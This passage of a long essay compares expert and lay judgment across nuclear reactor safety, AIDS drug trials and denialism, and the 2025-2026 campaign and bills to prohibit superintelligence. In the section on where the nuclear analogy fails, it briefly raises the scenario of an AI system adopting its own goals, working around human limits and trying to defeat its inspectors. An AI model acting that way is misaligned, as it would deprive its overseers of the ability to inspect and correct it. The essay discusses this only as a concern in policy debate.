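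The accident confirmed the critics' general claim that a severe accident was a realistic possibility. According to the official history, regulators and the industry had considered one barely credible. The accident also strengthened the General Electric engineers' points about control rooms and training. Afterwards the Commission demanded better operator training, encouraged wider use of simulators and had specialists assess the layout of control rooms.

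The accident at Three Mile Island did not bear out Kendall and Ford's argument that the emergency cooling system might not work after a large pipe broke. No large pipe broke, and the system was working until operators turned it down. Nor did the accident cause the mass deaths that critics had described. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident.

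Rasmussen's work was also better than its reputation in 1979 suggested. His team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than large pipe breaks, which regulators had concentrated on. Commercial reactors in the United States had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The chance of a core melting in that time was about 2 percent if the rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and about 18 percent if the rate was ten times higher. One accident favours the higher rate but does not prove it, which was more or less Lewis's point about uncertainty. Risk assessment of this kind now plays a major role in how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors.

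Officials with the best credentials made mistakes during the emergency too. The Commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, and alarming headlines followed. His staff later established that the vessel contained too little oxygen for an explosion. About 144,000 people left the area over five days.

### Why laypeople and experts ranked the danger differently

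Shortly before the accident, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, with 1 as the most dangerous. They published the results in *Rating the Risks* (1979).

| | League of Women Voters | Students | Business and professional club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
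| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

When the psychologists asked for the number of deaths in an average year, the League members and the students gave nuclear power a lower figure than anything else on the list. They still ranked it first because they expected enormous losses in a disastrous year, and because they saw its dangers as unfamiliar, involuntary and dreadful. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths per year.

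The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives a typical calculation for the worst reactor accident that analysts normally considered. The accident would kill 50,000 people and had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening per reactor per year. Multiplying the two gives 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, the same as for a machine that kills one person every 2,000 years on average. Someone can accept this arithmetic and still think the loss of a city is worse than 50,000 separate deaths, which is a judgement about what risk is acceptable.

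Laypeople may still have been wrong about how likely the disaster was, but the study cannot show that they were, because nobody knew the true probability. The study also defined "expert" loosely. Its 15 experts worked professionally on risk, but they included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and few if any of the 15 would have counted as experts on reactors.

Gene Rowe and George Wright made similar complaints about the whole literature in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001). They reviewed nine studies and found little evidence either that experts judge risk differently from the public or that they judge it more accurately. Researchers had often counted people as experts on hazards outside their own field. The experts also tended to differ from the lay groups in sex, age and education, which are linked to how people perceive risk. If a survey compares mostly male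 engineers with mostly female volunteers, it is hard to separate the effect of engineering training from the effect of sex. The review therefore leaves open whether experts judge risk better than laypeople.

### Two lessons for AI

The cooling hearings are the main evidence for listening to outsiders. Kendall and Ford found specialists whose employers had kept their doubts from the public, and made the AEC answer those doubts. The AEC's independent safety advisers had been urging more research since 1966, with little effect. Staff at an AI company may also have doubts that managers prefer not to publish, and outsiders who can question those staff and read their documents may learn more than they would from official statements.

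The accident record also supports this lesson. Weinberg credited reactor containment partly to public pressure, and the containment at Three Mile Island held. The Chernobyl reactor, which had a different design and no containment building, exploded in 1986 and spread radioactivity across much of Europe.

People who fear excessive regulation of AI draw the other lesson. According to Our World in Data, nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Where opposition to reactors led utilities to burn more coal, it probably caused additional deaths. Critics could correctly point out that the AEC had overstated its knowledge and still misjudge which power stations the country should build.

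Matthew Barnett cites the American nuclear industry to argue against an indefinite pause in AI development. He points out that building reactors is still legal in the United States, yet nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. He also cites Germany, where a three-month moratorium after Fukushima became part of a permanent exit from nuclear power. He fears that governments might unintentionally ban advanced AI by requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe, a standard they might not meet for decades.

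Barnett identifies a real danger for anyone designing such a rule, but public opposition was only one reason American nuclear power stopped growing. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island, when high interest rates, rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already made reactors less attractive. The Commission also issued full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

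His comparison also depends on knowing that nuclear power is safer than coal, which decades of operation have shown. A legislator in 1975 had no such record, and one considering advanced AI has none either. If AI turns out to be comparatively safe, strict rules will have done considerable harm, but the history of reactors gives no reason to assume that AI will be safe.

### Where the analogy fails

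Reactors were easier to assess than AI systems, partly because their basic physics was settled. Kendall and the AEC disagreed about how steam and water would behave in a damaged core, but they used the same equations, and an experiment could show whose assumptions were better. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a trained network will behave in situations that its training did not cover.

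Rasmussen's team could also estimate how often a component such as a valve would fail, because thousands of similar ones had already operated in power stations and factories. A neural network does not consist of separate parts with known failure rates. The same model may answer one request safely and a slightly different one dangerously, and someone may be searching for the wording that makes it fail. This is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates of the risk of extinction from AI unreliable. Even the reactor estimates, which drew on data about components, had error bars that were much too narrow.

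The third difference concerns expertise. Nuclear power had safety engineers, whose profession was to work out how a plant might fail and to show that its protections were adequate. Designing a reactor and assessing its safety were separate skills, and Hanauer's answer about Lauben shows that even people who worked on safety together differed in how well they knew particular parts of it. AI safety research is a younger field, and many of its members trained as machine learning researchers.

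Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on systems ranging from drones to nuclear plants, thinks AI developers lack much of what her profession takes for granted. She has also worked on AI, helping OpenAI analyse the hazards of Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argued that developers confuse safety with making a model follow human intentions or values. A safety engineer asks whether a system could cause harm in a particular setting, including when it does what its designers intended.

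An engineer has to know the setting in which a system will be used. Companies sell general-purpose AI models for almost any use, so nobody can list all the hazards or decide how reliable the model must be. Khlaaf recommends borrowing a practice from the makers of self-driving cars, who specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate. AI developers would first define a use, then identify what could go wrong, and only then choose the tests.

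Her approach suits a model that controls equipment or advises doctors. It is harder to apply to the scenario that worries Hinton, in which a system adopts its own goals and works around the limits people set. Unlike a valve, such a system could try to defeat the engineers who inspect it. Safety engineers would still help, because they are used to asking what happens when a protection fails, but they have no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else.

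Some lessons regulators learned from reactors do not depend on settled physics or failure rates. Before Three Mile Island, valves had failed and operators had made mistakes in much the same way at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the people who ran similar reactors. After the accident, the Commission set up an office to do so.

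## AIDS: activists who learned the science and a virologist who rejected it

AIDS activists went further than Kendall and Ford, who questioned nuclear engineers but never joined the committees that decided how to test reactors. By the early 1990s, activists with no medical training were voting members of committees that oversaw the US government's trials of AIDS drugs. During the same years Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist, insisted that HIV was harmless, though nearly all his colleagues believed it caused AIDS.

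The sociologist Steven Epstein studied both disputes. Half of his book *Impure Science* (1996) concerns the cause of AIDS and half concerns its treatment, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*. His earlier article, *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), explains how the activists persuaded scientists to take them seriously.

### How the activists gained credibility

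In the mid-1980s activists set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven treatments. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, warned in 1986 that relying only on official institutions for information was "a form of group suicide". At the time, activists directed most of their anger at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale. Later they realised that faster approval was little use if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the publicly funded trials.

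The protest group ACT UP brought more than 1,000 people to the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and protesters did the same at the NIH in 1990. The demonstrations made officials listen, but the activists had to learn the science to explain what was wrong with a particular trial.

Mark Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he discovered ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and could not understand them. After about ten readings she decided that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own lingo. Researchers who saw her mohawk and seven earrings expected her to know nothing, but they often took her concerns seriously once she spoke.

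This was interactional expertise, and some of the best evidence for it comes from scientists. Douglas Richman, a virologist, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the NIH's trials group, but that Harrington had since become a sophisticated and important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for the trials, said some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were brilliant, "even more so than some of the scientists".

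The activists also claimed to speak for patients. Researchers needed people to enrol in trials and follow the instructions, so they had a practical reason to deal with anyone who could say what patients wanted. But activists, people with AIDS and trial participants only partly overlapped. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, told Epstein: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." The leaders were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, and gay communities already had organisations, money and many doctors and scientists among their members, so other patients would have found the activists' success hard to copy.

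A third tactic was to combine moral arguments with scientific ones. Early trials had enrolled mainly middle-class white men. Activists said that it was unfair to deny women, drug users and ethnic minorities access to experimental drugs, and that trials should include the kinds of people who would later take the drugs. Some biostatisticians agreed with the second point.

Finally, the activists took sides in an argument that doctors were already having. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients and strict rules to produce a clean result, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the mixed patients and messy treatment of ordinary practice because doctors will have to apply the result there.

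Terry Sutton was at risk of going blind from a viral infection, but a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight excluded him because he had already taken another drug. Activists pointed out that such rules also spoiled the data, because some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them. A trial's records could therefore show that participants had followed the rules when they hadn't. Patients were well placed to know this, while researchers could not correct for violations they hadn't noticed.

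### What changed

Epstein credits the activists with winning support for broader entry criteria, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial, though he notes that many of these practices already existed in cancer research. The activists gained seats on NIH and FDA advisory committees and on the boards that review research at local hospitals. They also helped widen the official definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women with HIV.

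Meanwhile, the FDA created new ways to get drugs early. Kessler (1994), then the agency's commissioner, described them in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*.

| Route | Evidence required | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel track | The drug is "promising" | Free supply to HIV patients who could not join a trial |
| Treatment IND (from 1987) | The drug "may be effective" | Supply to seriously ill patients before approval |
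| Accelerated approval (from 1992) | An effect on a laboratory measure "reasonably likely" to predict benefit | Sale, on condition that the company later proves the benefit |
| Ordinary approval | Controlled trials, usually at least two, showing that patients benefit | Sale |

The usual laboratory measure for AIDS was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV depletes. In October 1991 the FDA approved the drug ddI mainly because it slightly raised patients' CD4 counts. About 26,000 people had received it through the parallel track. In April 1992 its manufacturer produced persuasive evidence that ddI helped patients, and Kessler called the case a success in many respects.

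### What some activists came to regret

*Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) describes how the FDA approved the next drug, ddC, for use with AZT, the first AIDS drug, on weak evidence from a study with many tiny groups. Richman, who had been so hard on Harrington's first talk, helped run the study. The manufacturer, Hoffmann-La Roche, promised follow-up studies but, Harrington says, never carried them out. In 1993 a separate trial found no sign that the combination was better than AZT alone for people who had already taken AZT.

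Doctors were left with drugs they did not know how to use, and they could not rely on CD4 cell counts to work it out. Kessler warned his audience about a trial in which heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known danger sign after a heart attack, but the patients who took them died much more often.

In June 1994 Harrington's new organisation, the Treatment Action Group (TAG), became the first AIDS activist group to ask the FDA to hold back a drug. Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir, the first of a new class called protease inhibitors, after testing it in fewer than 300 people for less than six months. TAG proposed a trial of 18,000 people instead. Everyone would take whatever standard treatment they chose, and half would also receive saquinavir and half a placebo.

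Peter Staley, a co-founder of TAG, explained the trial's size in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. He wrote that most earlier trials had been large enough to detect only drugs at least 50 percent better than AZT. A sample-size calculation supports his explanation. If 10 percent of patients on standard treatment die within a year, researchers need roughly 430 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that halves this rate. If the drug cuts deaths by only a fifth, to 8 percent, they need about 3,200 in each group.

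In 1988 ACT UP members wrote that giving a placebo to any seriously ill group was unethical. Epstein reports that by 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment had proved effective. "We were naive," TAG's Spencer Cox said in Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty*. "There are standards for a reason."

Other activists were furious. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that many speakers at an FDA hearing that September feared the discussion would endanger accelerated approval. Their argument was serious, because someone with a few months to live cannot wait for a trial lasting two to five years and may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug to none. Staley replied that early access mostly helped well-informed patients with good doctors, like himself. In the public clinics of New York, Newark and Miami, the standard treatment was AZT for as long as the patient could tolerate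 it, and doctors seldom tried newer drugs without proof that they worked.

TAG never got its 18,000-person trial, but Harrington reports that Roche doubled one of its main studies to 3,000 people and that another company, Abbott, used a design TAG had worked out. In February 1996 Abbott announced that its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington called the campaign a qualified success. He was judging his own work, but the ritonavir result was much clearer than any evidence the FDA had when it approved ddC.

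Supporters of quick access could also point to indinavir, a third protease inhibitor. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 1996, within weeks of approving ritonavir, using laboratory measures alone. It proved highly effective in combination with older drugs, and a long delay would have led to more deaths. The activists' experience with ddC showed that a drug's maker has much less reason to find out whether it works once it is on sale, not that fast approval is always a mistake.

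### Duesberg and the South African government

Duesberg had far better credentials than any of the activists. He was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences, and he was known for his work on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In 1987 he argued that HIV could not be the cause of AIDS, and he later blamed recreational drugs and AZT.

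His doubts had some basis in 1987. Researchers could find HIV in only a small share of a patient's immune cells, and they could not explain how it destroyed so many or why people usually fell ill only years after infection. As a retrovirus specialist, he was well qualified to raise these problems. But others could test his alternative explanation, which implied that heavy drug users without HIV should also develop AIDS. Researchers who followed groups of gay men in San Francisco and Vancouver found that AIDS developed in men with HIV and not in men without it, even when the uninfected men used drugs.

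Duesberg still believed HIV was harmless after the protease inhibitors provided another test of that belief. These drugs block a protein that HIV needs to reproduce, so it would be very hard to explain why one of them, ritonavir, halved deaths if HIV were harmless.

In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, was under pressure to provide AZT to patients and to pregnant women, who can pass HIV to their babies. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) describes how Mbeki announced that AZT was toxic and that the government would not supply it, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS at all. In 2000 he set up an advisory panel that included Duesberg and other dissenters as well as mainstream scientists.

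Mbeki was right that AZT has serious side effects, but the original trials had measured and published them, and a later trial had found that the drug protected babies and posed little risk. His government also restricted the use of nevirapine, another drug, which its manufacturer had offered for free, and obstructed a $72 million grant for KwaZulu-Natal province. The health minister promoted lemon juice, beetroot and garlic.

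### Estimating the deaths

Chigwedere and colleagues estimated how many people died because of the delay. For each year from 2000 to 2005 they took the number of AIDS deaths and multiplied it by the gap between the share of patients who received treatment and the share who could have:

deaths from delay = AIDS deaths × (feasible coverage − actual coverage)

| Year | AIDS deaths | Actual coverage | Feasible coverage | Deaths from delay |
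|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 people. Treatment does not cure AIDS, but on the paper's assumptions it would have extended these people's lives by an average of 6.7 years, or about 2.2 million years in total. The paper separately estimates that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not provide nevirapine in time.

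The feasible coverage column is the weakest, because nobody can observe what a willing government would have achieved. The paper's figure of 50 percent for 2005 looks cautious beside the 85 percent reached in neighbouring Botswana and the 71 percent in Namibia. But Botswana has a small fraction of South Africa's population and had far fewer clinics to equip. The total falls to 226,800 with a ceiling of 40 percent and rises to 503,300 with a ceiling of 70 percent.

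The death figures, which came from the UN's AIDS programme, were probably too high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model to South Africa's death records and found that adult deaths from HIV peaked at 231,000 in 2006. If the number was no higher in 2005, the formula gives at most about 62,000 deaths from delay that year instead of 86,400, although Johnson's figure excludes children. The true total could therefore be well below 330,000, though still very large.

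The economist Nicoli Nattrass reached a similar estimate by a different method, using as her comparison the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy on the drugs. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, from a website that campaigns against AIDS denial, gives her estimate as 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates are close partly by chance, since hers covers more years. But her comparison shows that treatment could expand faster within South Africa itself, which answers part of the objection about Botswana.

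These estimates measure the effect of the government's policy. They do not show how many people would have lived if Duesberg had never written about HIV, because Mbeki had other sources and made his own decisions.

### Why one challenge succeeded

In 1994 TAG and Duesberg both thought that the AIDS drugs on sale were toxic and that companies had oversold them. TAG designed a trial that could have proved it wrong, and when the protease inhibitors worked, Harrington wrote that they might control HIV better than any earlier treatment. He had also dropped ACT UP's earlier position on placebos, which made him very unpopular with other activists. Duesberg continued to defend his theory after results that should have led him to abandon it.

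Specialists heard out both the activists and Duesberg, who could talk to them as an equal. The activists won over biostatisticians, ethicists and some of the researchers they had shouted at, but Duesberg persuaded very few of the people who knew the evidence on AIDS best. His most powerful listener was a politician who could not assess that evidence.

The activists' claims also suited what they knew. They could report why patients avoided a trial or broke its rules, and many of their demands concerned how much risk a dying person may choose to take. Their argument that small rises in CD4 counts justified approving a drug went beyond this knowledge and was weaker, as the case of ddC showed. Duesberg knew retroviruses very well, but his claim was about what causes AIDS, and the decisive evidence on that came from following patients and testing drugs, which was not his field.

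### Trusting credentials, or trusting those affected

Someone who trusted credentials alone would have had no good way to assess Duesberg, whose credentials were as good as those of most of his opponents. Trusting the great majority of qualified people works much better here, since by 2000 they had tested his idea and rejected it, as physicists had with cold fusion. But someone who applied that rule to drug trials in 1989 would have ignored Harrington and Lein, whose complaints about entry rules were largely right. The majority view was weaker evidence on that question because Feinstein and others had already challenged it from inside the profession, and because researchers knew less than patients did about what happened in the trials.

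Trusting those affected works better on trial design, but it gives no answer when they disagree. In 1994 people with HIV were on both sides of the saquinavir dispute. The San Francisco chapter of ACT UP later denied that HIV causes AIDS, and having the disease gave its members no special insight into its cause. In South Africa, the Treatment Action Campaign, a group led largely by people with HIV, accepted the medical evidence and took the government to court over nevirapine, winning in 2002. An outsider could tell these groups apart only by looking at the evidence they relied on.

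Those affected still have a special claim to decide what risk to take. Terry Sutton was the right person to say how much danger he would accept to keep his sight. But neither he nor his doctors could know whether the drug would save his sight until somebody ran the trial.

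## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence: what a non-specialist's signature shows

AIDS patients didn't need to know much virology to say how much danger they would accept from an untested drug. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, would give the whole public a similar say over superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and keep control of it, and "strong public buy-in".

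Bloomberg named the duke before the Nobel Prize winner in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the statement calling for the ban. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* also lists Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and a priest who advises the Pope on AI. The statement's website at one point showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. By April 2026, a *Cheat Sheet* for citizens who lobby legislators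 gave the total as more than 136,000.

### What the two conditions ask of scientists and the public

The conditions give scientists and the public separate vetoes. Even if nearly all researchers agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because people feared for their jobs or thought it wrong to build such a machine. The prohibition would also stay if the public wanted superintelligence but researchers still disagreed about its safety.

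This roughly matches the division between the question of how likely severe harm is, which specialists can help to answer, and the question of what risk is acceptable, which no training can settle. The match is only rough because "safely" already includes a judgement about what chance of disaster is low enough. The organisers also did not specify which scientists would have to agree, and the surveys of AI researchers show how much depends on that choice.

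A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions but requires consensus that superintelligence "can be" built safely, where the 2025 statement has "will be". A sound method would satisfy the later wording. The 2025 wording also requires confidence that companies would use the method, and AI researchers know less about that than about whether the method is sound.

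Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Drug regulation is only partly similar, because a company may develop and test a drug before approval, whereas the statement would prohibit developing superintelligence. Researchers would have to reach their consensus from theory and from weaker systems. Until they did, the proposal would work as a ban.

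Signing also means endorsing a policy, and neither condition addresses whether the policy would work. Someone would have to detect and respond to violations in every country able to build superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio have no special competence in this, but some non-specialists who signed have relevant experience. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Jon Wolfsthal was a senior director at the National Security Council. Their support is better evidence than Hinton's that an international agreement is feasible, though a signature without reasons is weak evidence from anybody.

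### From the 2023 letters to the bills of 2026

The Future of Life Institute had organised an earlier letter in March 2023 asking companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. No major company did so. Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was founding his own AI company at the time, so a signature may show little even about what the signatory intends to do.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence statement that Sam Altman signed. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but proposed no specific policy. Both early efforts relied heavily on people in technology. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute and an MIT professor, said in a news report carried by Castanet that the argument had mostly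 been "the nerds versus the nerds" before 2025.

By the autumn of 2026 the demand had reached two legislatures. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek a treaty while Britain chairs the G20. The government declined to back the bill.

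US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills on 23 and 24 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the bills, which go well beyond the 30-word statement.

| | 2025 statement | UK bill | US House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is AI that | significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | can seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable human authorities | surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or can destroy or disempower humanity |
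| Less powerful AI | Outside its scope | The government would monitor and restrict "precursors" | No training or modification of systems that used at least 10²⁵ operations in training, until a new department has staff and safety rules |
| Position in late 2026 | More than 136,000 signatures by April | No government support; second reading scheduled for 13 November | In committee, as is the Senate bill |

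Neither bill had good prospects. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills like Sobel's rarely become law and mostly serve to pressure the government. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the American elections that November. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a ban, its supporters might need 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

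Campaigners had also made different demands. In October a group of YouTube creators launched Team Human's petition *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which called for an international slowdown. That month scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an oversight body and a register of serious incidents, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. A person could support either proposal and still oppose a prohibition.

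### Four things an advocate may do

In the organisers' press release, Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" and said that nobody knows how to control them. As a clergyman, he cannot know from his own work that such machines are dangerous, and his claim about control may come from researchers. But the judgements that the danger is unacceptable and the project immoral are his own, and he helps the organisers recruit others by letting them publish his words.

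| What the advocate does | Example | What a listener should check |
|---|---|---|
| Testifies that a claim is true | Stephen Fry says superintelligence would be a power nobody could understand or control | Whether the speaker has the relevant knowledge |
| Passes on an argument | Sanders cites Hinton | Whether the report is accurate and the argument sound |
| States what risk they accept | Respondents to a poll say superintelligence should wait | Whether they are among those affected and understand the choice |
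| Mobilises others | PauseAI's volunteers hand out flyers | Whether the campaign is honest and its policy would help |

Lack of expertise is a good reason to discount testimony. Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be beyond human understanding and control, but the usual definition covers only what a system can do. Whether people could control such a system is disputed, and Fry's career gives him no special knowledge of that question.

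When an advocate passes on someone else's argument, the listener can examine the argument and its source rather than the advocate's expertise. Common Dreams quotes Sanders asking what follows "if some of the world's leading scientists are concerned" about losing control of AI. Some of them are, and readers can confirm this without trusting Sanders's knowledge of computing.

Campaigners who relay expert opinion can still misstate it. PauseAI US tells potential volunteers that surveys of thousands of AI researchers "estimate a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction". That is close to the mean answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the median was 1 in 20, and the question also covered disempowerment short of extinction. ControlAI says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that top experts say AI poses an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement put the two side by side as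 priorities but did not compare the sizes of the risks. Even an eminent scientist could make these mistakes, which a volunteer could avoid by being careful.

In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, cites the head of MI5, the UK's AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report. The institute provides the report's secretariat, so the three sources are not fully independent. The report's account of how people might lose control of AI supports Hunt's concern but is not enough on its own to support a moratorium.

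Statements about acceptable risk need a different test. Everyone would be exposed to a superintelligence, so a duke or a broadcaster has as much standing here as a computer scientist. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The institute has an obvious interest in that result, so readers should check the wording of the questions, but they have no reason to discount answers from people without doctorates. Tegmark summarised the poll less carefully, saying that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5 percent who supported the present lack of regulation, and that group may include people with no opinion about superintelligence.

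Mobilising people takes organisational skill. PauseAI's volunteer tasks range from five minutes of sharing posts to five days a week of planning strategy, and few require knowledge of neural networks. Organisers are still responsible for what the crowd demands, and their skill at gathering support does not excuse them if the demand would make matters worse.

### What another signature adds

Goldman's warning about counting people who copy one another can be put into numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that nobody could control a superintelligence. A researcher then studies the question independently. If the claim is true, she has a 60 percent chance of agreeing with it, and if it is false she has a 20 percent chance, so her agreement is three times likelier if the claim is true. The reader can update with this formula:

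new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true ÷ chance of agreement if false)

| Who agrees | Multiply the odds by | Odds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One independent assessor | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A signatory who repeats the first assessor | 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| A second independent assessor | 3 | 9 to 9 | 50% |

A signatory who repeats the first assessor's view would have agreed with her whether she was right or wrong, so his agreement is no evidence that she is right. The reader's estimate would stay at 25 percent even if a hundred thousand signatories did the same.

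Most people fall between copying and judging for themselves. Suppose a signatory copies the first assessor half the time and otherwise judges the claim himself, as accurately as she does. Once she has agreed, he has an 80 percent chance of agreeing if the claim is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. His signature multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.33, raising the reader's estimate from 25 to about 31 percent.

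Refusals to sign are also evidence, although a list of signatures omits them. An independent assessor of the same quality disagrees with the claim 40 percent of the time if it is true and 80 percent if it is false. One such disagreement therefore halves the odds that the claim is true and would bring the reader back from 50 to 33 percent. Yann LeCun declined to sign the scientists' letter of October 2026 because he thought that recent incidents were mostly engineering errors. A reader who gives weight to Hinton's and Bengio's views should also give weight to his.

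These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how much more likely Hinton is to worry if worry is justified than if it isn't. Hinton and Bengio have also worked in the same field for decades and know each other's arguments, so the second signature adds less evidence than a fully independent assessor's would. Prince Harry presumably relied on researchers like them. If so, his signature adds no evidence about whether superintelligence can be controlled, but a government can still learn from it that one more person is unwilling to accept the risk.

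The organisers mostly wanted signatures for that political purpose. They wrote that the statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and Tegmark said, in the report Castanet carried, that he hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. Famous signatories are useful for this even if none of them has read a technical paper. But fame can inflate the apparent support. Team Human's creators advertise more than 300 million subscribers, and Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts neither unique people nor signatures, and that subscribing is not an endorsement.

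### How PauseAI and ControlAI treat expertise

PauseAI calls itself a community of volunteers that informs the public and talks to decision-makers. Its members often admit their limitations. One volunteer, who works in IT automation, wrote in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that he felt unsuited to advocacy "both temperamentally and skill-wise" but thought it worth doing because so few others did it.

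Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, trained as an evolutionary biologist. She explained her position in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation arranged by jacobjacob, a user of the forum LessWrong. At first she deferred to AI safety researchers who disliked political campaigning, because she knew little about machine learning and assumed she was missing something. Later she decided that she knew enough to question their views on politics. She was probably right, since training neural networks does not teach people whether protests work. She also admitted that there was much she did not know, and said that nobody better qualified had been willing to do the job.

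ControlAI puts more emphasis on authority. The British radio station LBC billed ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, as an "AI safety expert" above an article he wrote in September 2026. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* says he used to work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, but that alone does not show that he did research there. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti mostly cites researchers and chief executives on the danger itself, but he asserts on his own authority that slowing AI development "would do nothing" about the threat of extinction. Elmore wants a pause because it would give safety researchers more time, and many of them would agree that time could help. Miotti's claim deserves little weight unless he supports it with an argument.

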